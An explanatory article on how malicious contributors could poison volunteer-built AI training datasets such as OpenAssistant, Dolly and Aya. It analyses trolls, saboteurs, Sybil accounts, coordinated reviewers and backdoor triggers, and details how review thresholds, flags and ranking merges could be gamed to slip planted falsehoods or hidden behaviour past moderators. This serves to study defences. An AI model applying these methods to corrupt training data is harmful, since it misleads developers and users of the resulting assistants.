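# Malicious volunteers in crowdsourced conversation and annotation datasets

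## What are volunteer-built conversation datasets, and how could a contributor harm them?

A volunteer-built conversation dataset is a collection of requests and answers that members of the public write, review and rank, and that anyone may use to train an AI assistant. The language model underneath an assistant such as ChatGPT is first trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it is given. At that stage, it may respond to a question with an answer or with five more questions, since the web has pages of both sorts. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on a much smaller collection of examples. Companies mostly pay people to produce these examples, but some open projects have asked anyone willing to help, and those projects have to account for contributors who want to harm them.

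### How example conversations train an assistant

Suppose one person writes the request "My tap water smells of chlorine. Is it safe to drink?" Another person answers that it usually is, that waterworks add a little chlorine to kill germs, and that the smell fades if the water stands in an open jug. Instruction tuning further trains a language model on many such pairs so that it behaves as an assistant. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes instruction tuning on its own dataset, in which the model was trained to predict only the replies, with the requests as context. The model therefore learns directly to produce bad replies, whereas a bad request matters mainly because of the reply somebody attaches to it.

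Suppose the request has three replies. Reply A is the answer above, reply B is the single word "Yes", and reply C calls tap water unsafe and recommends a particular brand of filter. Two people rank the replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. Preference data consists of records like these, which show which answers people ranked higher. All three put C last and two put A above B, so a reasonable merged order is A, B, C.

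A reward model is a model that learns from preference data to score answers, and its scores then steer the training of the assistant. Kilcher and colleagues built theirs from a language model whose final layer they replaced, so that it gives a single number *r* for a reply instead of predicting the next word. For every pair in which people preferred reply *w* to reply *l*, training lowers the quantity

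−log σ(*r*(*w*) − *r*(*l*)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the model already scores A two points above C, the quantity is about 0.13 and there is little left to learn. If a dishonest ranking puts C above A, the same scores give about 2.13, and training pushes the score of C up and that of A down. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the ranker was honest. In the last stage the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training moves the assistant towards answers with high scores. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that this stage can amplify whatever distortion the reward model has picked up from its raters.

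### OpenAssistant, Dolly and Aya

OpenAssistant, which the German non-profit LAION started in 2022, was the largest volunteer effort of this kind in 2023. More than 13,500 volunteers took part. Its dataset holds 161,443 messages in 35 languages, of which people submitted 152,867 and machines generated the rest. The messages form conversation trees, in which replies branch from an opening prompt so that several answers to the same request can be ranked. The organisers wanted human-written data because the large laboratories kept theirs private, and most open datasets consisted of text generated by language models from fixed lists of instruction types. Kilcher and colleagues considered such text limited in complexity and quality.

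The software company Databricks built its dataset for a legal reason. Its first Dolly model had learned from ChatGPT output, and OpenAI's terms forbid using that output to build competing models, so customers could not safely use Dolly in business. Databricks' *Free Dolly* (2023) reports that more than 5,000 employees wrote some 15,000 requests and answers for a replacement dataset in March and April 2023. They wrote them for a contest, according to SiliconANGLE's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, an open-source AI like ChatGPT for commercial use* (2023). "Volunteer" describes these employees only loosely, since they were paid and known to their employer. A "contributor" is any person or account, volunteer or employee, that writes, reviews or ranks data for a project.

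The Aya project aimed to serve languages other than English. Cohere For AI, the research arm of the company Cohere, ran it for about a year with 2,997 registered users in 119 countries. In *Aya Dataset*, Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) report 204,114 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages. They wanted fluent speakers because almost all instruction datasets were in English, and because machine translation of those datasets introduces errors and often misses the cultural context.

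Developers now rely more on machine-written data. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the growing use of models to generate both instructions and preference judgments. For example, *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes collecting prompts from earlier open datasets and having models generate the reasoning that leads to the answers. But volunteer data is still in circulation, and other projects reuse it. The OpenAssistant team mixed Dolly's records into the training of one of its own models. Singh and colleagues translated existing datasets, including Dolly, into 101 languages for a larger companion collection. Databricks suggested using its employees' prompts as samples from which a language model could generate millions more. Through any of these kinds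 of reuse, a planted falsehood could reach developers who have never looked at the project it came from.

### What a contributor can do

The most obvious way contributors can harm a dataset is through what they write, and all three projects let everyone who joined write. A writer can submit falsehoods, abuse, slanted accounts or copied text. A writer who supplies only requests has less direct influence, but can still fill a dataset with one topic or with leading questions.

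Some projects let contributors edit each other's work. Aya's contributors could rework existing prompts and answers, and from halfway through their project, Databricks' employees could pick a colleague's question, rephrase it and answer it. An editor can insert an error into a sound answer, and a reviewer who skims may still judge the answer to be good because the rest of it is well written. Aya released original contributions alongside the edited versions, so a model would have been trained on both the correct answer and the corrupted one.

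OpenAssistant's volunteers rated messages on five-point scales for qualities such as politeness and creativity. Aya's volunteers rated prompts and answers, and these ratings contributed to a public quality score for the person who had written them. A dishonest rater can praise bad work or mark down good work, which may affect the author as well as the text. OpenAssistant's moderators consulted a list of accounts with many negative labels, reports and down-votes, which they called the Trollboard, and they could delete everything an account had written. A few determined raters could have pushed an honest contributor up that list, although a moderator who read the messages might have noticed.

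Ranking means ordering several answers to the same request. Rankings affect a reward model as described above, but they can also determine which answers an assistant is trained on during instruction tuning. Kilcher and colleagues trained one of their models only on the top-ranked conversations, which left out answers that rankers had pushed down.

Contributors can flag a message as spam, hateful, sexual or otherwise unfit. In OpenAssistant, spam flags from several users automatically removed a message and every reply beneath it. A group could therefore delete other people's answers by flagging the prompt above them. This harm is harder to notice than a planted falsehood, because the deleted answers don't appear in the published conversations. As a partial remedy, OpenAssistant published a separate file of messages it had filtered out as spam, which outsiders can check for wrongly rejected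 ones.

Peer review, in which contributors rate or flag each other's submissions, is both a defence and a means of attack. Giving reviewers more power to remove bad material also lets dishonest reviewers remove more good material.

### Who might misuse these powers

Malicious contributors differ in what they want and in how easily a reviewer can spot them. The table shows what each might submit in reply to the question about tap water.

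| Contributor | Aim | Possible reply | What a reviewer would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troll | To annoy or amuse people on the site | An insult, or a joke about poison | The abuse, at a glance |
| Points-seeker | A high place on the leaderboard | A ChatGPT answer, probably correct | Little, unless the text has telltale phrases |
| Partisan | To spread a view or promote a product | True facts chosen to discredit the waterworks | The slant, perhaps only after many such messages |
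| Saboteur | To make the dataset or the model worse | A confident answer with a wrong safety limit | The error, after checking the figure |
| Backdoor attacker | To plant behaviour that stays hidden in ordinary use | A filter advertisement, only where the request contains an odd phrase | At most an odd phrase and an odd answer |

Data poisoning means deliberately placing examples or labels in training data to change how the trained model behaves. By this definition, the partisan, the saboteur and the backdoor attacker are poisoners. The troll and the points-seeker usually are not, because they may not care how the model behaves. Their submissions can still spoil a dataset.

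Some contributors chase points because projects reward quantity. Aya gave two points for an original prompt and answer and up to three for rating and editing an existing pair, so a contributor in a hurry could earn more by editing other people's text. OpenAssistant held back many of its points until other users had judged the contribution, which discourages careless work but also gives contributors a reason to seek friendly judges. Pasting in machine text defeats the purpose of a project like Dolly, whose value lay in being free of ChatGPT output, even if the text is accurate and well written.

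A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen word or phrase, called the trigger. In the tap-water example, a model with a backdoor would answer correctly in ordinary use but recommend the filter whenever the odd phrase appeared. A developer who tested the model without that phrase would see nothing wrong. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes backdoors from attacks on a few selected inputs and from attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy. It adds that, in systems that many parties train jointly, an attacker usually has to control a large share of the parties to lower overall accuracy. If the same holds for volunteer datasets, a saboteur who wants to make the model worse overall has a harder job than a contributor who plants a backdoor.

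Members of the public have poisoned AI systems before. NIST's cases include Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and took down after less than 24 hours of contact with users, and Gmail's spam filter, which attackers tried to confuse with millions of emails. Both systems kept learning from new input after release, so attackers could watch the effect and try again. Contributors to a volunteer dataset get no such feedback, because collection ends before most developers train on the data, but any poison in the published file stays in every copy of it.

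A lone poisoner faces reviewers who may disagree, but a coordinated group, in which several accounts act on a shared plan, can approve its own messages and flag those of others. The accounts may belong to several people, or they may be Sybil accounts, which one person secretly runs to gain more votes or reviews. Projects generally count accounts rather than people, so Aya's 2,997 registered users would be fewer than 2,997 people if anyone signed up twice.

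### Honest error and honest opinion

Much of what looks like sabotage is ordinary error. Singh and colleagues found a contributor with 3,684 submissions in English, Somali and Standard Arabic who had misunderstood the task, entering the beginning of a text as the prompt and its continuation as the answer. The mistake was not malicious, but by volume it disrupted the dataset more than most trolls could. Databricks also warned users that Dolly's records may contain typos and factual errors.

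Judgments of other people's answers are noisier still. In some cases no correct ranking exists. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long. People may also make up a preference on the spot because the form requires one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the most inconsistent raters from preference data flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The result could depend this heavily on who was counted without anyone lying. Honest raters can even make the same errors, since shared instructions and working conditions may bias them in the same direction, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out. Agreement between accounts is therefore weak evidence of a coordinated attack.

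Honest opinion can also be unrepresentative. In OpenAssistant's survey, 89.1% of respondents identified as male and the median age was 26, though only 270 people answered, about one contributor in fifty. Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, described the company's workforce as mostly male, with "very few doctors, very few musicians", in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023). The skew was most extreme in Aya, where one person supplied all the Zulu contributions and another supplied all the Sindhi ones. There is no sign that either acted in bad faith, and without them the dataset might have had no Zulu or Sindhi. But a partisan in the same position could have slanted all the contributions in a language without help.

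These people differ from a poisoner in intent, which a dataset does not record. It holds texts, marks and account names. The people running a project can see that an account is often wrong, or always votes with the same four others, but they have to guess why.

### Getting released and having an effect

To change a model through its training data, a coordinated group must first alter the published dataset. It can do this by getting its own material past the release rule, the test a submission must pass to be published, or by voting to keep other people's material out. Its success depends on how the project admits and reviews contributors and how many reviewers belong to the group. A poisoning method that works in the laboratory does no harm if reviewers reject the examples. The altered dataset must then change a model trained on it, which depends on how much of the training data the group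 controls, what other data the developer adds, and whether the developer uses the rankings. If the group completes only the first step, the dataset is worse, but an assistant trained on it may still be sound.

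## How did OpenAssistant decide which volunteer messages to release?

OpenAssistant normally released a message for training if three contributors had reviewed it, enough of them had accepted it, and the conversation around it was finished. The project's server software applied this rule. Moderators could delete a message at any point, and so could ordinary users if a handful of them flagged it.

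The organisers expected some dishonest contributors. Open Assistant, the introductory page of the project's code repository, warns of "unreliable potentially malicious users" and plans for several votes from independent users on every set of answers. The finished platform also required several reviews of each message, although software can't easily tell whether the people behind different accounts are independent.

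### Signing up and getting a task

Suppose a volunteer wants to answer the question about chlorine in tap water with a safe limit that is ten times too high. They first need an account. According to LAION's *Privacy Policy*, volunteers could register on the website with an email address or with an account on Discord, the chat service where the project's community met. People who used email logged in by clicking a link the site sent them. They had to control the address, but Kilcher and colleagues describe no check of who they were. One person could therefore create Sybil accounts by registering with several addresses.

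The platform linked every response to an account, so moderators could find everything a user had written. The published files replace names with a code for each account. The codes show which messages came from the same account, but not whether one person used several accounts.

LAION's *OpenAssistant Data Collection MVP*, slides from just before the January 2023 launch, lists three main tasks: continuing a conversation, labelling a message and ranking replies. Volunteers could do these on the website or in private messages with a Discord bot. On the finished platform, they could also write opening prompts, and they continued conversations as either the "prompter", who asks, or the "assistant", who answers. People wrote the messages for both roles.

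The 13,500 volunteers completed more than 625,000 tasks, about 46 each on average. But Kilcher and colleagues found that a small number of power users contributed a large share of the dataset, and that the more engaged users also did more of the annotation. A message's three reviewers were therefore more likely to be regulars than the number of volunteers suggests.

Volunteers could choose a type of task or let the site assign whichever type was most needed, but they had less control over which message they received. LAION's *Classifying an assistant reply*, the instructions for reviewers, tells them to expect "a random message written by another person". Someone who wanted to approve a friend's answers would have had to wait for the site to offer them, though the wait would have been shorter in a language with few messages.

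The platform also limited each user to eight unfinished tasks within five minutes. This prevented anyone from reserving many messages, but a fast worker could still finish as many tasks as they liked.

### From opening prompt to finished tree

Volunteers wrote far more opening prompts than others could answer, so the organisers ran a lottery that let only a fixed number go forward at any time. In the first release, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversation trees consisted of a single prompt in the lottery, and only 10,968, or about one in six, were complete. At that rate, someone would have had to plant about thirty prompts for five to grow into full conversations. The lottery did not hinder a person who answered other people's prompts, because the site asked for answers only to prompts that had already been drawn.

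Each tree passed through a series of states, which determined what tasks the site gave out for it. During "initial prompt review", several volunteers labelled the opening prompt. If their labels indicated spam or unsuitable content, the tree moved to "aborted low grade" and dropped out of the dataset. Kilcher and colleagues considered this review crucial because several dozen later tasks might depend on one prompt. They say the review came after the lottery, but in the second release, which covers the period up to November 2023, many prompts still waiting for the lottery had already passed review. The organisers may have changed the order.

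A tree that passed entered the growing state, in which volunteers wrote replies and reviewed each other's. When asking for replies, the site prioritized messages that had fewer than two. Once the tree was large enough, it moved to ranking, sometimes after waiting in a backlog. The site took trees from the backlog as others finished, and also whenever a language had fewer than 20 ranking tasks available. A tree with enough rankings became ready for export. Finished trees make up the file that Kilcher and colleagues recommend for most purposes, including instruction tuning. They also released a larger file that includes unfinished trees, so a message could be public even if its tree had not completed every step.

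Trees could also end as "halted by moderator". Despite the name, software also halted a tree if more than 25 users skipped the task of replying to one of its messages. Many skips may mean a prompt makes no sense, but people also skip difficult or dull questions, so the rule could have ended good specialist conversations that nobody had objected to.

The table gives the main settings at the time of the paper by Kilcher and colleagues.

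| Setting | Value | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of an opening prompt | 3 | Number of reviews to collect before the tree could grow |
| Reviews of a reply | 3 | Number of reviews to collect for each later message |
| Acceptance threshold | 0.6 | Score that a prompt or reply needed to pass |
| Replies per message | At most 2 | Limited the branches at each point in a tree |
| Prompter replies per assistant reply | 1 | Gave each answer a single follow-up |
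| Tree depth | At most 5 | Limited the length of a conversation |
| Target tree size | 9 messages | Told the software when a tree had enough messages |
| Rankings | 3 | Number of rankings to collect for competing replies |
| Red flags | More than 4 | Deleted a reply, or aborted the whole tree if the flags were on its opening prompt |
| Skipped replies | More than 25 users | Halted the tree |
| Active trees | At most 100 | Stopped requests for new prompts while the limit held |
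| Prompts in the lottery | At most 1,000 per language | Stopped requests for new prompts in that language |

These values are consistent, because a tree with one opening prompt, two answers, one follow-up to each answer and two answers to each follow-up has nine messages. The complete trees in the first release averaged 8.4 messages.

The organisers changed the settings during collection, though, and this is visible in the published data. Some answers rank as low as sixteenth among the replies to their prompt, which would be impossible with a limit of two replies. Calculations from the table may therefore not hold for messages processed under other settings.

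### Three reviews and an acceptance score

Reviewers saw a message together with the conversation that led up to it. They marked whether the message was spam and whether it broke particular rules, for example by containing hate speech or somebody's personal details, and rated it on five-point scales such as quality and politeness. They always received the full set of questions for opening prompts and assistant replies. For follow-up prompts, they received the full set only one time in ten and otherwise saw just the mandatory questions. This sensibly reduced reviewers' work, because prompts matter less than replies in instruction tuning.

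After the reviews, the software compared the message's acceptance score with a threshold of 0.6. Kilcher and colleagues give the threshold but not the formula for the score, which was part of the tree manager, the code that moved trees from one state to the next. LAION's *Introduction to Open Assistant for developers* gives the location of the server's code but does not reproduce it, and no copy of the tree manager was found. The formula is therefore unconfirmed, and the evidence about it is indirect.

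The simplest possibility is that the score was the share of reviewers who accepted the message:

score = 1 − (reviewers who rejected it ÷ all reviewers).

With three reviewers, the score can then be only 1, 0.67, 0.33 or 0. A threshold of 0.6 lets a message through if at least two of the three accept it, so it has the same effect as a simple-majority threshold of 0.5.

If the software had instead scored messages on quality, by converting the five-point ratings to numbers between 0 and 1 and averaging them, one harsh reviewer could have blocked an answer that the others thought good. For example, two ratings of 0.75 and one of 0.25 average 0.58, and the message would have failed.

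Quality ratings probably did not count toward the score. Kilcher and colleagues describe storing the ratings "for later analysis and application", but say that spam labels from several users removed a message automatically. The second release also includes a message that passed review with an average quality rating of 0.416 from three reviewers. This single case is weak evidence, because a machine wrote the message and the threshold may have been different at the time.

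Language probably counted, since wrong language tags were a frequent reason for rejection. Low quality was another, which leaves some doubt, although reviewers may have marked very poor messages as spam. If the software subtracted the average of each label, spam and wrong language, from 1, a single reviewer who ticked both would have lowered the score to 0.33 and rejected the message alone.

It is also unconfirmed whether people could review their own messages. LAION's instructions in *Classifying an assistant reply* describe the message as coming from "another person", which suggests that the site did not show users their own messages. The site could have done this only by comparing accounts, so someone with a second account might still have been given their own messages to review.

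Volunteers could also label any message, even if the site had not assigned it to them. Kilcher and colleagues do not say whether these voluntary labels counted towards the three reviews. Some published messages have as many as twelve reviews, which could mean that voluntary ones counted, but an earlier setting that required more reviews would explain this equally well. If voluntary reviews did count, members of a coordinated group could go straight to a friend's answer and approve it, instead of depending on the site to assign it to them.

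Red flags worked separately from the acceptance score. A fifth flag deleted a reply, and a fifth flag on an opening prompt ended its whole tree. Kilcher and colleagues mention no way for an author to appeal. However, the server kept the messages and only marked them as deleted, so a moderator could in principle have looked at them again.

### What the guidelines asked of volunteers

LAION's *Guidelines* asked volunteers who wrote answers to include only information verified by credible sources, unless the user requested otherwise. Writers had to warn users about the dangers of acting on medical, legal or chemical advice. If a user asked for an opinion, writers had to give at least two common viewpoints without presenting them as the assistant's own. They could not paste text from other sources, including ChatGPT, or hide facts "to present a particular narrative". The volunteer who gave the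 wrong chlorine limit would have broken these rules, and so would a partisan who collected true facts to discredit the waterworks.

LAION mainly wanted variety in prompts. It told volunteers to ask about real needs, vary their phrasing and avoid submitting nearly the same prompt twice. It also told them to avoid requests that the assistant could only refuse or that tried to override its purpose. A volunteer who submitted one leading question many times would have broken the rule on repetition, but a reviewer who saw only one copy would have had no reason to object.

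Kilcher and colleagues found, though they give no figures, that models trained on the data behaved much as the guidelines described. This suggests that many volunteers followed the guidelines, but it is little evidence that their answers were accurate, because a model can learn a polite tone and a habit of adding warnings from factually wrong answers.

Reviewers were supposed to put accuracy and helpfulness first. They had to look up facts they were unsure of, and to set aside their own beliefs when judging an opinion the user had asked for. Most volunteers seem to have understood the site, since about 81% of the 270 people who answered the organisers' survey agreed that it was clear what to do. It is unknown how many of them checked facts before rating an answer.

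The definition of spam made it hard to reject a false answer. LAION defined a spam reply as unrelated text that contributes nothing to the conversation, and an answer that gives the wrong limit for chlorine is still related to the question. A reviewer who knew the right limit and followed the definitions could give the answer a low quality rating or mark it as a bad reply, a label that covered incorrect information. If the acceptance score depended only on spam and language, however, neither choice would have stopped the answer.

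Slanted answers were even harder to deal with. The review form had boxes for hate speech, sexual content and personal details, but none for one-sidedness, so reviewers could report it only through the quality rating. Reviewers also judged one message at a time, and a slant may be noticeable only across many messages.

Reviewers had to skip an answer if they couldn't tell whether it was accurate. This kept guesses out of the ratings, but it may have helped dishonest reviewers. Suppose five people receive the chlorine answer. Two are friends of its author, and the other three are honest but don't know the subject. If those three skip it, the friends provide two of the three reviews it needs. An answer on a more specialised subject would have lost more of its honest reviewers this way.

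### Merging the rankings

Volunteers who ranked replies dragged two or more answers to the same message into order. LAION asked them to put correct answers first, then answers that admitted to not knowing, then incorrect ones. It also asked them not to judge by length, although the page for writing answers had a progress bar that encouraged longer ones. Volunteers could also mark all the answers as factually incorrect.

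People often disagreed about the order, so the software combined their rankings into one using a variant of ranked pairs. This voting method, devised by the economist Nicolaus Tideman, settles the strongest preferences between two answers first. Kilcher and colleagues explain it with the same three rankings as in the tap-water example: A, B, C twice and B, A, C once.

The software first counts how many people prefer each answer to each other answer.

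| Preference | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A over C | 3 | 0 |
| B over C | 3 | 0 |
| A over B | 2 | 1 |

The software then takes the preferences from strongest to weakest and draws an arrow for each from the winner to the loser, skipping any arrow that would complete a loop. Here it draws the arrows from A to C and from B to C first, then the arrow from A to B, and none of them completes a loop. It ranks A first because no arrow points to A. After it removes A and A's arrows, no arrow points to B, so B is second and C is last.

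The check for loops matters when a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C and a majority prefers C to A. This can happen even if every individual ranking is consistent. Suppose three people rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A and two rank them C, A, B. Then five of the seven prefer A to B, five prefer B to C and four prefer C to A. The software draws arrows for the first two preferences and leaves out the third, which is the weakest and would complete the loop. The final order is A, B, C.

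With only three rankings, the method can't always settle a loop this way. In any loop among three answers, each preference is then held by two people against one, so none is weakest. The result depends on which tied preference the software takes first, and Kilcher and colleagues don't say how it chose. In a few trees with many replies, the order may therefore depend partly on chance.

With a limit of two replies per message, there was only one pair to compare, so ranked pairs gave the same result as a majority vote among three people. One dishonest ranker could not overrule two honest ones who agreed, but decided the order whenever they disagreed. Honest people often differ about which of two decent answers is better, so that ranker could have changed quite a few results without standing out.

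A low rank did not normally keep a message out of the dataset. The software stored the rank with the message, and developers could decide whether to use it. Kilcher and colleagues say they also collected rankings for quality control and spam filtering, but they describe no rule that removed an answer for ranking last.

### Points, levels and leaderboards

The organisers could not pay their volunteers, so they gave them points. An answer earned more than an opening prompt because it took more work, and its writer could later earn many more points if other users accepted it and ranked it highly. Volunteers lost points if others labelled their work as spam or voted it down. The site showed daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards, and volunteers with enough points rose through levels. Under the plan in Open Assistant, top contributors would also receive merchandise.

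Points depended on other users' opinions, so a false answer that readers liked could earn more than a correct one they found dull. Losing points would do little to deter a saboteur who did not care about the leaderboard.

Levels rewarded persistence, and Kilcher and colleagues considered giving experienced users more interesting tasks in future. They do not describe giving extra weight to high-level users' reviews, so a review from a new account appears to have counted as much as one from somebody who had contributed for months. This kept the project open to newcomers, but it also meant that a person with several new accounts did not have to build up a reputation before their reviews counted fully.

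### The Trollboard and the moderators

Messages labelled as containing hate speech, sexual content, personal details or other breaches of the guidelines went to human moderators. Users could also report messages to the moderators through the site or the project's Discord server. The moderators were volunteers too, and there were far fewer of them than ordinary users, so they needed a way to decide which users to review first.

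The Trollboard, OpenAssistant's list of accounts with many complaints, brought together complaints that might have looked minor one at a time. A reviewer who disliked an answer about chlorine could not easily have known that others had complained about its author's answers on medicine and law, but a moderator could have seen this at once. Kilcher and colleagues call the Trollboard effective, though they don't report how many people it identified or how many of them had acted in bad faith.

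The board's order may have depended heavily on how much people wrote. If the board added up complaints, an honest volunteer with 2,000 messages and one complaint for every fifty would have had 40 complaints and ranked above a saboteur with 20 messages and a complaint about each. Dividing complaints by the number of messages would have avoided this, but Kilcher and colleagues do not say whether the board did so.

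Moderators could, at their own discretion, delete everything a user had written. This was useful against people who had pasted in text from ChatGPT, whom the organisers banned. It saved moderators from judging hundreds of messages individually, but also removed any good ones among them. Deleting a message also deleted the replies beneath it, so removing a prolific writer of prompts could destroy the work of many volunteers who had answered them.

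Deleting someone's messages may also not have removed all of their influence on the dataset. Kilcher and colleagues don't say whether moderators cancelled a banned user's reviews and rankings of other people's messages. If they didn't, answers that a dishonest reviewer had helped to approve would have stayed in the dataset.

### How a polite, false answer could pass

The volunteer with the wrong chlorine limit writes a friendly answer in good English, says they are not a professional and suggests asking the local waterworks. They wrote it themselves, so the automatic search for ChatGPT's stock phrases finds nothing. The answer contains no abuse or personal details that would bring it to a moderator. Reviewers see that it answers the question, and those who don't know the limit either skip it or, if they are in a hurry, accept it because it sounds right.

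Volunteers are most likely to catch the error during ranking, when they read two answers to the same question. If the other answer gives a limit ten times lower, they can see that at least one must be wrong. Somebody may then look up the figure, rank the false answer last and perhaps flag it. If the other answer gives no limit, volunteers have no such warning, and they may even rank the false answer higher because it is more specific.

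The Trollboard would help only if enough people had complained about the same author. Somebody who wrote fifty accurate answers for each false one would probably have stayed well down the list. Moderators could have found such a person by checking a sample of released answers against reliable sources, but Kilcher and colleagues report no such check. They used software that detects toxic language to compare deleted and retained messages, and this software would give a polite false answer a low toxicity score. They suggest that volunteers may have deleted some non-toxic messages because of factual errors, but do not say how often this happened.

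If the answer gets three favorable reviews and nobody flags it, it appears in the finished file, possibly ranked second. If it is ranked second, developers who use the whole file will train a model on it, unlike those who use only the top-ranked conversations.

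## Who could contribute to Dolly and Aya, and what was checked before release?

Only Databricks employees could contribute to Dolly, whereas anyone with a Discord or Google account could contribute to Aya. Neither project documents a rule for excluding entries that someone had judged to be bad. Databricks relied on knowing who its contributors were, and Aya relied on its contributors to correct each other.

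### A contest among Databricks' employees

OpenAI had trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on about 13,000 examples of requests and answers, with the help of some 40 paid labellers. Databricks hoped its own workforce could produce a better dataset. Its employees were busy, so the company set up a contest with prizes for the top 20 contributors and a leaderboard updated nightly. The organisers had doubted they would get even 10,000 records, but they had more than 15,000 within a week.

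The usual figure of more than 5,000 authors is probably too high. Tech Brew reports that Databricks had 5,000 employees in total, so nearly all of them would have had to take part. Databricks mentions only "thousands" of employees in its dataset card, the page that describes the published data. It doesn't publish how many records each person wrote, but a contest with 20 prizes gives a few people a reason to write many.

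Employees could write in eight categories. The last column of the table shows what a reader of the published record could use to check an answer.

| Category | Typical task | What a reader could check the answer against |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | Name the capital of France, or explain why people like comedies | Outside sources, if the question is factual |
| Closed questions | Give the ratio of protons to neutrons, using a passage about atoms | The attached passage |
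| Information extraction | List the facts or measurements in a Wikipedia paragraph | The attached passage |
| Summarisation | Shorten a Wikipedia passage | The attached passage |
| Brainstorming | Suggest things to do with friends at the weekend | Common sense |
| Classification | Sort items into animals, minerals and vegetables | Usually common knowledge |
| Creative writing | Write a poem or a love letter | Nothing factual |
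| Free-form | Anything else | Depends on the request |

An employee who wanted to plant the false chlorine limit would have done best to write an open question, because the record would contain only the question and the answer. In a closed question, the false answer would contradict the passage next to it unless the employee altered the passage too, which was possible because contributors pasted in these texts themselves. The records don't include the address of the Wikipedia article, so a reader would have had to find the article to notice the change.

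### Rules without a documented review

Databricks told employees not to use any web source except Wikipedia, and to use that only for certain categories of request. It also told them not to use generative AI to write requests or answers.

These rules did more to protect the company's right to publish the text than to ensure its accuracy. Taken literally, they barred an honest employee from looking up the chlorine limit on a waterworks' website before answering an open question. OpenAssistant, by contrast, asked its writers for information that credible sources had verified. Some of Dolly's factual errors may therefore come from employees who followed the rules and relied on memory.

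Databricks doesn't describe any software or reviewer that checked for copied or machine-written text. The contest also favored people who broke the rule, since they could paste in ChatGPT's answers much faster than a colleague could write their own. The company kept its instructions short so that employees would complete more tasks, and it acknowledged that this may have reduced "rigorous compliance". It ended that passage of the dataset card with "Caveat emptor", a warning that users take the data at their own risk.

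Employees could answer a colleague's question, but were supposed to choose only questions they could be expected to answer correctly. This was the closest thing to peer review. A chemist who picked the chlorine question might have supplied the right limit. But Databricks doesn't describe anyone comparing the new answer with the old one, or removing the old one if it was wrong, so the dataset could have contained both.

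Neither the announcement nor the dataset card mentions a step for approving or rejecting records. Databricks may have done some informal checking, since it states that to its knowledge the data contains no private person's identifying details. Any such checking was not thorough, because after publication Databricks had to remove records whose request and response were identical, which a very simple program could have found beforehand.

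At two minutes per record, a dozen people could have reviewed all 15,000 records in about a week, or 500 hours of work in total. They would have missed some errors that looked plausible, but they could have caught obvious sabotage and perhaps some of the pasted text.

### What employment deters

Only Databricks employees could contribute to Dolly, which made Sybil accounts much harder to create. An OpenAssistant volunteer could register with several email addresses, but a Databricks employee would have needed several jobs or colleagues' logins. An outsider would first have had to get hired, and the contest filled the dataset in about a week, before most outsiders had heard of the project.

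Sabotage was also riskier for Databricks employees, who could be fired, than for OpenAssistant volunteers, whose messages could be deleted. To run its leaderboard, Databricks must have tracked who wrote each record, at least during the contest, so it could probably have traced a bad record to its author.

This threat deters people only if somebody finds the bad record, and Databricks documents no review that would have found it. An employee with a grievance, or one paid by a competitor, could have submitted a politely worded falsehood at little risk. Writing about 20 records a day for a week, or 150 in total, would have supplied 1% of the dataset. Because the contest rewarded output, this pace would have looked like enthusiasm. Several colleagues could also have acted together without false accounts, although each additional person would have made it more likely that someone talked.

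Using employees as contributors does even less to prevent carelessness. An employee who writes ten answers between meetings may get a date wrong without meaning any harm, and won't fear being fired for it. Prizes for the most productive contributors may have made carelessness more common.

Outsiders can do little to trace either problem in Dolly, because its published records contain a category, a request, any reference text and a response, but nothing that identifies the writer. Someone who finds a false answer in OpenAssistant or Aya can look up everything else from the same account, but in Dolly they would have to check the other records one by one.

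### Signing up for Aya

Aya needed speakers of many languages in many countries, so its organisers made joining easy. At first, volunteers could sign in only with a Discord account. Singh and colleagues found that Discord was inaccessible or little used in some countries, so they added Google accounts. Registrations from several new countries then rose sharply. The accounts let the site award points over several visits, but they didn't verify anyone's identity. One person could have registered with several free accounts, and Singh and colleagues describe no check for this.

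New users filled in a form with their country, age range, gender, languages and dialects. The site then offered them tasks in the languages they had chosen, without testing whether they knew those languages. In their dataset card, Singh and colleagues report that ages in the published data range from 0 to 121, which suggests that nobody verified the answers on the form.

Most people presumably answered honestly, because a volunteer gains nothing by claiming a language they can't write. But someone who wanted to avoid scrutiny could have chosen a language with few other contributors and used machine translation to produce passable text. If any of those contributors were fluent, they might have noticed the awkward phrasing.

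### Writing, editing and rating

Aya divided its work into three tasks. A volunteer first wrote a prompt and an answer, which the project called an original annotation. A second volunteer could then rate the pair thumbs-up or thumbs-down and edit either part. If the second volunteer edited it, another volunteer could compare the new version with the old one and rate the change from 1, "much worse", to 5, "much better". A reviewer who gave less than 5 could edit the text again.

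Suppose somebody answers the chlorine question with "Yes, usually." A saboteur rewrites this as a friendly paragraph that explains why waterworks add chlorine and gives a safe limit ten times too high. The reviewer sees both answers side by side and has to decide which is better. A reviewer who doesn't know the limit may well give the edit a 5, because the rest of the paragraph is an improvement.

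The project's guidelines asked for correct answers but also encouraged editors to add detail, since many existing answers were only a word or two long. Edited answers were 25% longer on average than the versions they replaced. Singh and colleagues also found that longer pairs received more approval, with a correlation of 0.27. This suggests that keeping a false answer short would not have helped it win approval. But the correlation is weak, and longer answers may often have been better, so it doesn't show that reviewers valued length above truth.

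The site showed reviewers the name of the person who made each edit. This helped volunteers who knew each other give useful feedback, but also made it easy for members of a coordinated group to recognise and praise each other's work. An honest reviewer might also have hesitated to give a well-known contributor a low rating.

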